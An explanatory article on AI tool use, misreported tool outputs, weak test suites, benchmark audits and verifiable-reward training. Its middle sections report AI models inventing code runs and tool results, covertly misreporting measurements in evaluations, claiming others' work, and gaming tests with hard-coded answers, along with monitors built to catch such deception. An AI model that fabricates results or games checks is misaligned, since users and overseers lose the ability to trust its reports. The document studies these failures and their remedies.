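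Many older benchmarks have almost no room left for improvement. An undated chart from OpenAI shows o4-mini with tools scoring 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Olympiad proofs require little calculation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* reports that an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems without code or other tools.

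Tools still reduce errors when a problem requires a search. *MathConstraint* (2026) consists of puzzles that ask for an arrangement satisfying a list of conditions, and software can check each answer. With Python, a model can write a program that tries the possibilities. The table compares the *MathConstraint* results with older ones, and its last column gives the net share of wrong answers that the tool removed.

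| Test | Model | Without running code | With code | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Codex | 63.1% | 71.6% | 23% |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 92.0% | 97.2% | 65% |
| *MathConstraint* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% | 64% |
| *MathConstraint* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% | 44% |
| *MathConstraint* | GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% | 42% |

On GSM8K, the gain from running Python shrank from 8.5 points with Codex to 5.2 with GPT-4, but only because GPT-4 already gets most of the problems right without it. Python removed a larger share of GPT-4's errors than of Codex's.

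On the search puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 52 points with tools. Without them, it reasoned less than other models and tended to settle on arrangements that broke the conditions. *MathConstraint* concludes that reasoning and tool use can partly replace each other, and that the test with tools measures a different skill, that of turning informally stated conditions into a search program. GPT-5.5 still failed on about a fifth of the puzzles with Python available.

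*BeyondBench* (2025) tests calculators and code execution separately. On an easy comparison task, GPT-5 scored 92.4% without tools, 92.8% with a calculator and 97.2% with code execution. The calculator's 0.4-point gain could easily be chance. Code execution was also the best tool on all the NP-complete tasks, where solutions are quick to check but no known method finds them quickly in every case. Today's strong models seem to benefit from Python mainly for bookkeeping and search.

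### Training models to call code

PAL turned every problem into a program. Later work let models decide when to use a tool, and more recent work trains that decision with automatic rewards, according to *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026). *VerlTool* (2025), for example, adds a tool-use term to the reward for correct answers to encourage the model to try Python.

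Access to an interpreter doesn't by itself teach a reasoning model to use it well. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) describes models that go back and forth unproductively when their own reasoning conflicts with the interpreter's result. The paper's method inserts hints into examples of reasoning where code would help, then trains on just 30 good examples. The trained models used about 30% less text at 32 billion parameters and 50% less at 1.5 billion than models reasoning in words alone.

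*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports larger benefits on hard competition problems. Models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, allowed up to 128 Python calls per problem, improved by 14.0% and 14.8% on average. Their answers were also shorter, because a line of code replaces a long calculation by hand, and they mostly kept their ability to solve problems without tools. So even a model that could do the arithmetic itself may save time and money by running code.

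### When the interpreter returns a wrong number

Python multiplies whole numbers of any size exactly. Other operations can give a wrong answer without an error message.

**Rounding.** Python stores a number like 0.1 in binary with limited precision, and the stored value is very slightly too large. Suppose a model writes this program to find how many 10-cent coins make a dollar:

```python
total = 0
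coins = 0
while total < 1:
    total = total + 0.1
    coins = coins + 1
```

A program that counts ten-cent coins by adding 0.1 until the total reaches 1 returns 11 instead of 10. After ten coins the total is 0.9999999999999999, which is still below 1, so the program adds another. Counting in cents, with 10 in place of 0.1 and 100 in place of 1, gives the right answer.

Large numbers lose digits in the same way. In Python, 60000000000000003 / 3 gives 2e+16, or 20,000,000,000,000,000, but the true quotient is 20,000,000,000,000,001. Division with a single slash keeps only about 16 significant digits, and this quotient has 17.

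**Integer division.** In Python, a double slash divides whole numbers exactly and discards the remainder, so 60000000000000003 // 3 gives the correct 20000000000000001. It gives the wrong answer when a question requires rounding up. If 100 people travel in buses with 30 seats, 100 // 30 gives 3, which leaves ten people without seats. Negative numbers can also cause errors, because −7 // 2 is −4 in Python, whereas C and Java round the same division to −3.

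Mathematicians often type 2^3 for 2 × 2 × 2, but in Python the caret compares the binary digits of two numbers, so 2^3 gives 1. The correct Python expression is 2\*\*3.

The algebra library SymPy simplifies x²/x to x as soon as a program enters it. If the program then solves x²/x = 0, SymPy returns x = 0, although x²/x is undefined there because the denominator is zero.

A model can set up the right equation and still have to choose among its solutions. Suppose $20,000 earns $1,000 more over three years with compound interest than with simple interest. The rate x must satisfy 20000(1 + x)³ − 20000 − 60000x = 1000. This equation has three solutions, about 12.6%, −13.2% and −299%, and the program has to pick the one that makes sense. If the model drops a zero and subtracts 2,000 instead of 20,000, SymPy will still solve the equation, but the only real solution is about −309%.

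A model can write a correct program and still draw too broad a conclusion from its output. For example, a model asked whether n² + n + 41 is always prime might test every n from 0 to 30, get a prime each time and conclude that the formula gives a prime for every n. This holds up to n = 39, but at n = 40 the value is 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

Testing whether a code interpreter causes reasoning errors requires problems that code alone can't solve. *From Proof to Program* (2025) collected competition problems for which another model judged Python useful but not sufficient, and tested models on them with and without an interpreter.

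## Does the model report what the machine returned?

The model usually reports what the machine returned, but not reliably enough to be trusted without checking. In the program-writing method of 2022, the program's output was normally the answer. A chatbot that uses tools writes the final answer itself, and it can make four kinds of mistake when it does. Suppose a user asks for a year's total expenses, and the correct figure is $4,310.

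| What goes wrong | What the machine did | What the user reads | Visible in the log of tool calls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model claims a run that never happened | Nothing | "I ran a script and got $4,380." | Yes, there is no run |
| The model changes a correct output | Returned 4310 | "The total is $4,130." | Yes, the numbers differ |
| The model passes on a wrong output | Returned 3950, because a bug dropped the last row | "The total is $3,950." | No, the numbers agree |
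| The model overstates what the check covered | Added up January to June and returned 2140 | "The total for the year is $2,140." | Only to someone who reads the program |

### Code that never ran

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model had described running code that it never executed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports test results for the later model, acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions and said it had completed tasks when it hadn't.

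Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, gave 13 models simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping, and counted the runs in which a model reported a tool's result when no tool had returned anything. The rate was zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3, a small downloadable model. These are probably underestimates, because Gurram's counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged. All 13 models are old by now.

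Much of the problem came from the software that passed text between the model and the tools. It ended a run as soon as the model wrote a final answer. In 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model was used and no tool ran, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same message. The software never ran the tool, so the user got the model's guess at the result. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% through an interface built for tool calls.

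Invented results can look correct to a reader. A crude text-matching score accepted 63.4% of one set of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers because they mentioned the right city or event. A comparison with the correct tool outputs accepted 5.6%. Three people who marked 100 answers against a short description of each task did better, but a majority of them still accepted eight answers in which the model had called no tool and described a plausible result.

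Simulated tools might have made the models more likely to invent results, so Gurram also ran four OpenAI models on 80 other tasks with real tools, including a calculator and Python. The models invented results in 11.6% of runs with real tools and 13.8% with simulated versions of the same tools, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Correct outputs that don't reach the answer

There is less evidence on how often models alter or ignore a correct output, but Gurram's figures give a rough upper limit. Among seven models, the share of runs that used the right tool inputs but still ended in a wrong answer or action ranged from 0.3% to 10.4%. GPT-4o-mini had the highest share, equal to about a quarter of the runs in which it got the inputs right. Some of these wrong answers only left out a value, so altered numbers must be rarer than these figures.

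A model may also report a problem when the tool has worked. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of how agents (models that carry out tasks by calling tools) handle faults, this happened in 26.8% of trials in which the tool call had succeeded.

A model could also change a result on purpose. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a test that gives the model one tool for taking measurements and another for reporting them to an auditor, then checks whether the model misreports them. Across 24 test environments, o3 took covert actions in 5.12% of cases and GPT-5 in 2.46%. A "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, made for testing and lacking the usual safeguards, did so in 28.36%. These figures are averages over many kinds of deception, so they don't show how often the models falsified measurements.

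### Wrong outputs that do

People can often tell that a number is wrong without knowing the right one. *Tools Fail* (2024) gives the example of 120 × 131, which must end in zero and be above 10,000. The paper tested whether models could spot such errors by giving them 300 short arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25. The last of these has the wrong sign, 205 is far too large, and 21 has the wrong last digit, because any whole number multiplied by 5 ends in 0 or 5.

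Today's strong models could redo all of these sums themselves, but a tool is their only source for something like a bank balance. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with requests for fictional balances, stock levels and medical results. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to call a tool that never returned a usable value. It responded dishonestly in 14.10% of cases, either giving a value without a warning or blaming a rule or limitation that didn't exist.

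The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool announced its failure:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| An error or timeout message | 0.0% |
| "OK", with the value cut off | 3.5% |
| "OK", with no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", with the needed field missing | 14.0% |
| "OK", with out-of-date information | 18.6% |
| "OK", with a garbled value such as #Zx!! | 23.3% |
| "OK", with the value replaced by [REDACTED] | 45.3% |

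The 45.3% is less alarming than it looks, because Sethi and colleagues also counted a response as a fabrication if it repeated the useless text as the answer. Readers would soon notice that "The current balance is #Zx!!" is not a real balance, but they could believe an invented balance of $4,182.30.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* found a similar gap with plausible wrong values. Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible wrong value as one in 58.8%. They also raised a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so some of the 58.8% probably came from general suspicion.

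A tool can also return a correct answer to the wrong request. Gurram changed one detail of a model's first tool call after the model had written it, for example replacing London with Manchester. When the altered call ran normally, 71.0% of final answers were wrong, against 26.3% for the same tasks without the change. In more than half of the cases that went from right to wrong, the model never repeated the call with the correct detail. Across the whole experiment, comparing the final answers with the correct outputs showed a 22-percentage-point increase in errors, but grading by three language models, based on descriptions of the tasks, showed an increase of only 2.5 points.

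### Checks that covered less than the answer claims

A model might test whether n² + n + 41 is prime only up to n = 30, then write that it checked the first hundred values. The program's output would be correct but the model's report would be false, and checking all hundred values would have shown that the formula gives a composite number at n = 40.

Published tests seldom separate misreporting a tool's output from claiming work that was never done. OpenAI gave models coding tasks they couldn't complete, for example because they had no network access or the task was too large. It classed 47% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 17% of GPT-5's. Its definition covers any response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, so both overstated and invented checks would count.

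Later models have not improved steadily. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 each redo the last turn of real coding sessions by its own staff, and used an automatic monitor to classify the results. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often in several categories, and one of the significant increases was in acting as though existing work was its own. Nearly all of the misbehavior was minor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

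### Why models misreport

One explanation is imitation. People who write "I ran this and got 42" have usually run something, so a model trained on their text learns to write the same sentence whether or not it has run anything. OpenAI suggests more generally that models pick up some deception from their training text. Imitation seems plausible to me as a partial explanation, but the experiments above can't test it because they all compare finished models.

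A second explanation is that training rewards models for claiming to have done the work. In an informal post, Halstead and Westover consider a user who asks a model to work through a factorisation program step by step. A grader that sees only the answer can't tell whether the model followed the steps, so it will tend to prefer a response claiming that it did. A false claim is least likely to be caught when the model can already guess the result. This fits a small test on one model, o3-mini, which made more false claims about its working when the request mentioned that the number was prime. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* speculates that training may have rewarded o3 for successful tool calls, including some fake ones. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check this.

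The effects of the surrounding software and of unannounced failures have better support, because researchers varied the interface or the tool's message and saw the rate change. But an error message doesn't always help. In OpenAI's test with broken browsing tools, o3 responded deceptively 61% of the time, and in the matching training tasks OpenAI either switched the tools off or made them return error codes.

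### Logs, reruns and other remedies

Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" as the retrieval status before answering. Dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of 688 test items, 92 improved and one got worse. Most of the bad outputs in this test were visibly unusable, so the added sentence may help much less when the output is a plausible wrong number.

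**Showing the log.** If the log is written by the software that runs the tools, and not by the model, anyone who reads it can spot invented runs and altered numbers. Few users will read a long log, and comparing it with the answer automatically is difficult. Gurram tried withholding any answer that contained a number missing from the tool outputs. With GPT-4o-mini, only 24% of the answers withheld for this reason were to questions the model otherwise got wrong, compared with 56% of all its answers, so withholding answers at random would have worked better. The rule had wrongly flagged list numbering and parts of dates. His more careful comparison, which matches temperatures with temperatures and allows for averages and unit conversions, needed separate code for each of 38 kinds of question.

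A genuine log entry doesn't show that the tool did useful work, either. OpenAI tests its models for a behaviour it found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, which it calls "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

An independent rerun of the code doesn't rely on the model's account of the output. Gurram replayed 10,396 logged tool calls and got the same output every time, apart from the dates in forecasts. This worked because those tools always return the same output for the same input. His calendar tool didn't, because several sessions were changing the calendar at once. Rerunning a call that sends an email or deletes a file would perform the action twice, which is why OpenAI built a simulator of tool responses for its GPT-5.5 test. A rerun also repeats any bug in the program, so it can't catch the dropped row in the expenses example.

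**Copying the output by program.** Software can insert the tool's result into the answer, as the 2021 calculator for school maths problems did. This rules out miscopied and invented numbers, but the model still writes the surrounding words and can put "the total for the year is" before a six-month total. The software will also copy garbled output such as #Zx!! in place of a balance unless it checks the format of the result.

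OpenAI trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks, including ones with disabled tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The rate of deceptive responses fell from 61% with o3 to 11% with GPT-5 when browsing tools were broken, and from 87% to 9% on questions about a missing image. Both situations closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable questions from other researchers, the share the model correctly declined to answer rose only from 44% to 53%. GPT-5 also differs from o3 in other ways, so the training may not account for all of the improvement.

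An automatic monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive in conversations representative of real use. On OpenAI's own test conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. OpenAI rewarded admissions of failure. Penalizing every mismatch between log and claim instead would require comparing the two automatically, and with a comparison as crude as Gurram's number-matching rule, many honest answers would be penalized.

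## What does it show when a program passes its tests?

A model can honestly report that its program passed the tests even when the program is wrong. A pass covers only the inputs tried, which are usually a tiny sample of those the program could receive. How likely a passing program is to be correct depends on how easily wrong programs pass the tests and on what share of the candidate programs were wrong to begin with.

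### How a wrong program survives

Suppose a program gives wrong answers on a fraction e of its possible inputs, and a tester picks inputs at random. One test misses the fault with probability 1 − e. If the picks are independent, n tests all miss it with probability (1 − e)ⁿ.

| Share of inputs that fail (e) | Survives 10 tests | Survives 100 tests | Survives 300 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically never |
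| 1% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

If a program fails on a fraction e of inputs, a tester needs about 3/e random tests for a 95% chance of catching the fault. The faulty leap-year program, which checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, is wrong in three years out of every 400, so it would pass tests on 100 random years 47% of the time. A tester who knows the rule about century years can catch the fault with one test, on 1900.

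People usually choose tests rather than drawing them at random. This makes a pass stronger evidence when the tester picks awkward inputs such as 1900, an empty list or a negative number. A pass is weaker evidence if many tests examine similar cases, which *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) mentions as a reason not to trust a high average number of tests, or if the tester shares the programmer's mistake and writes down "true" as the expected output for 1900. Programmers and models also often edit a program until it passes, and the tests are then no longer an independent sample of its behaviour.

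### What a pass is worth

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs and 30% of them are right. All the right ones pass the tests, and so do 20% of the wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 300 | 140 | 440 |
| Fails | 0 | 560 | 560 |

Of the 440 programs that pass, 300 (68%) are correct. In general, if a share r of the candidates is correct and a share f of the incorrect ones passes, a passing program is correct with probability r / (r + (1 − r) × f).

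Passing the same tests is much weaker evidence that a program is right when the problem is harder. If only 1% of 1,000 candidates are right, 10 right programs and 198 wrong ones pass, so a passing program is right about 5% of the time. This matters when a model makes hundreds of attempts at a hard problem and keeps one that passes.

The 20% in this example is realistic. In *CodeHacker* (2026), the tests for three widely used sets of competition problems accepted roughly 15% to 25% of the wrong programs. They also rejected 1% to 4% of the right programs on ordinary problems, and 13% to 17% on problems with several valid answers. If 15% of the right programs in the example failed, 45 of the 605 rejected programs would be right.

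### Adding tests to an old benchmark

HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks with about ten tests each, was a standard test of models' programming in the early 2020s. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, used a system called EvalPlus to raise the average to 764 tests per task, and GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. About one in seven of its programs that passed the old tests therefore failed the new ones. The ranking of models also changed, with two open models beating ChatGPT on the new tests but not on the old ones.

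One task asks for the sorted, unique elements that two lists have in common. ChatGPT put its result into a Python set, which removes duplicates but doesn't keep the order. When the common elements are 2, 3 and 4, the set happens to come out sorted, so the program passed. When both lists are [6, 8, 1], it returns 8 before 1.

Liu and colleagues also looked for small sets of tests that would do the work of the large one, which makes it possible to compare the number of tests with how well they were chosen:

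| Tests used | Average per task | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Original, plus enough to run every branch of the code that the full set runs | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Original, plus enough to catch every wrong program that other models wrote | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Full set | 764.1 | 76.2% |

About four extra tests per task, picked because they had exposed real mistakes, lowered the score by 9.7 points out of a possible 12.2. Tests picked to run every branch of the code lowered it much less. Programmers often judge a test suite by how much of the code it runs, called coverage, but a line of code can run without a test checking its result.

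The reference solutions, which supply the expected outputs, also had faults. Liu and colleagues found 18 across the 164 tasks. One date-checking program rejected 31 December 1999. It was meant to reject the 31st only in the four months with 30 days, but a missing pair of brackets made it reject the 31st of every month. None of the original tests caught this.

Tests for competition problems had similar gaps. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* describes how DeepMind's researchers generated extra tests for their problem collection by altering existing inputs, then filtered the problems, which cut the estimated rate of false accepts from 62% to 4%. *Codehacks* (2025) describes an experiment on problems from the contest site AtCoder, in which extra random tests exposed misjudged submissions on 43.1% of the problems.

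### Tests that reject right programs

A test suite can also fail a correct program. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) describes a problem that asks for T divided by X and allows an error of up to 0.001. A model's program printed the quotient to ten decimal places, and the official tests accepted it. Another set of tests compared the output with the stored answer character by character and rejected the program. Such a comparison treats 2.6666666667 and 2.666666667 as different answers to 8 divided by 3.

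*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that on 35 of 122 competition problems, solutions labelled correct failed the problem's own tests. Some of these problems have several correct outputs, but their tests accept only one. In other cases, software had altered the test inputs in ways that broke the problem's rules, for example by using zero where the problem specifies a positive number. A correct program doesn't have to handle such inputs, so it can fail these tests.

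### OpenAI's audits

By 2026, developers mostly compared models on larger tasks from real software projects. SWE-bench Verified has 500 of these tasks, each built from a problem reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model receives the report and the project's code and writes a code change, or patch. Hidden tests taken from the original fix determine whether the patch is accepted. Engineers screened the set in 2024, with three reviewing each task.

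In February 2026 OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a new audit. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one, with another team checking every fault they reported. It judged that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions:

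- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the original fix. One task asks a diagram tool to read type hints in Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem under another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.
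- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% is a share of the tasks OpenAI audited, though The Decoder reported it as a share of the whole benchmark. The 82 or so faulty tasks are about 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved consistently. Their tests clearly can be passed, but they may be too easy to pass, and an audit that starts from failures is poorly suited to detecting that.

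A model can also pass because it has seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that were close to impossible to solve from the description alone. In its reasoning on one task, the model recalled that a particular version of the software had introduced the parameter the tests required.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. In the audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Investigating agents, which could run code in each project, then examined the flagged tasks several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken and the engineers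 judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are. Tasks that the filter missed were never reviewed, so the true share could be higher.

OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it benefits if people blame faulty tests for its models' failures. The Decoder made a related point about the earlier audit, that calling a benchmark contaminated casts doubt on rivals' scores. However, the specific examples are easy to check, and a separate review reached a similar result. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks. About half of the 480 had faults in the grading software or its set-up. In 156, or 21% of the benchmark, the tests demanded something the instruction didn't state or contradicted something it did state.

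### How often do wrong patches pass?

Both reviews found many more tests that reject correct patches than tests that accept wrong ones. Dan and colleagues classified only 34 tasks as having insufficient tests, including one whose tests would pass a storage function that never finds anything. OpenAI's agents found low test coverage in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the company's engineers found it in 9.4%.

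A program can pass its tests without solving the task. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 try to do this on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Even after all the repairs to the benchmark, it succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One of its patches, for a task about rewriting database queries, was a table of the 16 queries in the tests. The model could read the tests in one of its two attempts at each task, so the 23% reflects what the tests allow, and ordinary use should produce fewer such patches.

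Two estimates of how many ordinary passes are wrong on DeepSWE, another set of software tasks, differ widely. *TestJack* (2026) describes a system that writes new tests from the task description and uses a test only if the reference solution passes it. Rajan reports that the system refuted 43.5% of the passing attempts. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from the leaderboard of a later version of DeepSWE and confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong.

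Most of the gap probably comes from what each counts as wrong. Of Rajan's 1,344 patches, 542 (40%) behaved differently from the reference on some requirement in the instructions, which is close to TestJack's figure. Requiring two models to agree that a patch was wrong left 47. A stricter review by a model kept 12 of those and judged 20 harmless and 15 unclear. Many differences, such as the order or format of an output, may not matter to the user. Rajan calls the 12 a lower bound, and no person checked the verdicts. The true rate could therefore lie almost anywhere between the two figures, and finding it would require people to decide what each instruction meant.

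### Repairing a test suite

When a wrong program passes its tests, the obvious fix is to add a test that catches it, and developers increasingly have a language model write that test. Rajan's audit, first published in June 2026 and extended through November, covers environments for training models to write code, where a model is rewarded for a wrong patch that passes the tests. One model found such patches, a second wrote tests to block them, and a third judged whether each new test would work. Rajan then ran the new tests to check whether they did.

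Of 105 new tests that gave a clear result on the reference solution, 65 (61.9%) failed, so adding them would have made the suite reject a correct program. The causes included a wrong import path and an expected output that was the opposite of the documented one. The judging model's claims that a test blocked an incorrect patch were false in 30 of the 61 cases that running the code could settle. In one experiment, the model reported 7 of 8 vulnerable tasks as repaired, but running the code confirmed only one.

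The remedy is to run every new test on both the correct solution and the known wrong one. A new test is useful only if the first passes it and the second fails. With the correct leap-year program and the one that checks only divisibility by 4, the possibilities look like this:

| New test | Correct program | Faulty program | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 should return "false" | Passes | Fails | Keep |
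| 2024 should return "true" | Passes | Passes | Drop, because it doesn't catch the fault |
| 1900 should return "true" | Fails | Passes | Drop, because the test is wrong |

The judging model had approved 61 tests that could be settled by running them. Of these, 31 belonged in the "keep" row, 16 passed on both programs and 14 failed on the correct one. The sample is small, with eight vulnerable tasks from two software projects, but the check takes few resources and doesn't depend on the sample. Rajan later applied it to 324 wrong patches from a public training set and obtained a working test for 290. For the other 34, none of the model's tests met both conditions.

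Rajan's first results show why the attacks also need checking. The June version reported that the tests for 14 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (28.6%) accepted a wrong patch. On three of those 14 tasks, the "wrong" patch was the correct fix, and the rate dropped to 22.4%. A stronger attacking model raised it to 57.8%, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests.

A test can meet both conditions and still reject correct patches. A test that imports `get_annotation` passes on the original fix and fails on most wrong patches, but it also fails on every correct patch that uses another name. To catch this flaw, the test has to be run on several correct solutions. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) scores test suites on groups of correct and wrong patches for the same problem, and according to Rajan only 9.21% of model-written suites accepted the correct patches and rejected the wrong ones. To avoid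 this problem, Dan and colleagues had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, write a solution from the repaired instruction alone. They kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

A new test may also be too specific to the patch that prompted it. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) points out that a test which fails before a fix and passes after it can cover only one form of the bug and so lead a model towards a partial repair.

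### Stronger checks

Software can generate thousands of inputs, but an input becomes a test only when something supplies the right answer, or at least a way to recognise a wrong one. The stronger checks differ mainly in where they get that answer or method.

| Check | What the output has to match | What a failure shows | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written tests | Outputs that a person wrote down | The program disagrees with that person | Faults nobody thought of |
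| Comparison with a reference program | The reference program's output | The two programs differ on this input | Faults that both programs share |
| Property-based tests | A rule that every right output obeys | The program breaks the rule | Wrong outputs that obey the rule |
| Counterexample search | The problem's own rules, on an input built to break this program | The program is wrong, if the input is legal | Faults that the search doesn't find |

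EvalPlus checks a candidate program by comparing its outputs with those of a reference program. ChatGPT writes about 30 inputs for each task, and software alters them to produce up to 1,000 more, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. For about half of the tasks, Liu and colleagues wrote conditions such as "n must be above zero" so that the software could discard illegal inputs. The candidate fails if its output differs from the reference program's on any remaining input.

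Testing against a reference program requires that program to be correct, so the method suits benchmarks better than a user's new problem. If the two programs' outputs differ, that doesn't show which program is wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that random tests against reference programs caught 274 of 381 patches already labelled wrong, or 72%. The tests also flagged 16 of 257 patches labelled correct, and someone then has to check the requirements to see whether the label, the input or the reference is wrong.

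**Property-based tests.** The tester writes a rule that must hold for every input, and software checks the program against it on many inputs. For the list task above, the output must be in order, without repeats, and every item must appear in both lists. ChatGPT's program breaks this rule on [6, 8, 1], and the tester can see this without a reference program. But a program that always returns an empty list obeys the rule, so the tester has to add that no common item may be missing. For leap years, one rule is that any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 of them. The faulty program finds 100, but a tester who believes the same faulty rule would also write 100, and the test would miss the error.

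**Searching for a counterexample.** One failing input shows that a program is wrong, just as one equation refuted Euler's conjecture. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called ARBITER to look for such an input. It receives a competition problem and one candidate program, but not the official tests or a reference solution. After running its own experiments, it gives a verdict, an explanation of the suspected fault and a short program that prints an input on which the candidate should fail. A separate judge checks that the input is legal under the problem's rules, then runs the candidate on it and compares the result with a reference solution. Anyone with the judge's software can therefore check the input without relying on ARBITER's explanation.

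ARBITER found a working counterexample for 62.67% of wrong programs, up from 40.61% before training. On a set of 900 programs, its verdicts were right 87.41% of the time, up from 71.41% before training. Two thirds of those programs were wrong, so rejecting every program would have scored 67%. Its verdicts also helped choose among programs written by a smaller model. With 64 programs for each problem in a standard set, a random choice was right 66.2% of the time and a choice guided by ARBITER 82.6%. The best possible score was 86.3%, because for some problems none of the 64 programs was right.

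The hardest programs in these tests had passed a contest site's standard tests before other users found inputs that broke them. ARBITER broke 50.66% of these programs in one attempt. If it did as well on the 140 wrong programs that passed in the earlier example, about 70 would remain alongside the 300 correct ones, and a program that passed both checks would be correct about 81% of the time instead of 68%. Deng and colleagues treat a legal input that breaks a program as establishing that the program is wrong, even if the official tests accepted it. They don't treat a failed search as establishing that the program is correct, which would take a proof.

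## What happens when passing the check becomes the training reward?

A developer who can check a model's answers automatically can also train it by rewarding every answer that passes. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and it has brought large gains in maths, programming and formal proof. It also makes flaws in the check matter more, because a model in training may make millions of attempts and becomes more likely to repeat whatever passed, even if it was wrong.

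### The training loop

Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A machine checks each answer and scores it, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training software works out a baseline, often the average score of the group.
4. The software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that answers above the baseline become more likely and answers below it less likely.

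Suppose a model answers the coat question from the first section eight times, giving the correct $100 three times and $96 five times. The baseline is 3/8, or 0.375. Each correct answer is 0.625 above it and each wrong one 0.375 below. The simplest formula for the adjustment, known as a policy gradient, is:

g = (1/G) × Σᵢ (rᵢ − b) × ∇θ log πθ(oᵢ | q)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| q | The question |
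| oᵢ | The model's i-th answer to it |
| G | The number of answers, here 8 |
| rᵢ | The reward for answer i, here 0 or 1 |
| b | The baseline, here 0.375 |
| θ | The model's weights |
| πθ(oᵢ \| q) | The probability that a model with weights θ gives answer oᵢ to question q |
| ∇θ log | The change in the weights that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest |
| Σᵢ | Add up the results for all G answers |
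| g | The direction in which the software moves the weights, by a small step |

The step makes answer i more likely when rᵢ − b is positive and less likely when it is negative. If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every rᵢ − b is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), gives the chance of getting both passes and failures as 1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ, where p is the model's chance of passing and K is the number of answers. With eight answers, that chance is 99% when p is 50% but 8% when p is 1%. The method therefore needs questions that the model already gets right some of the time.

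*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, uses a version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It divides rᵢ − b by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives +1.29 for each correct coat answer and −0.77 for each wrong one. GRPO also limits how far one update can go. In Tan's training runs, there was no further gain from raising a token's probability by more than 28% or lowering it by more than 20%. DeepSeek added a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which it replaced every 400 steps.

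### Learning without a worked solution

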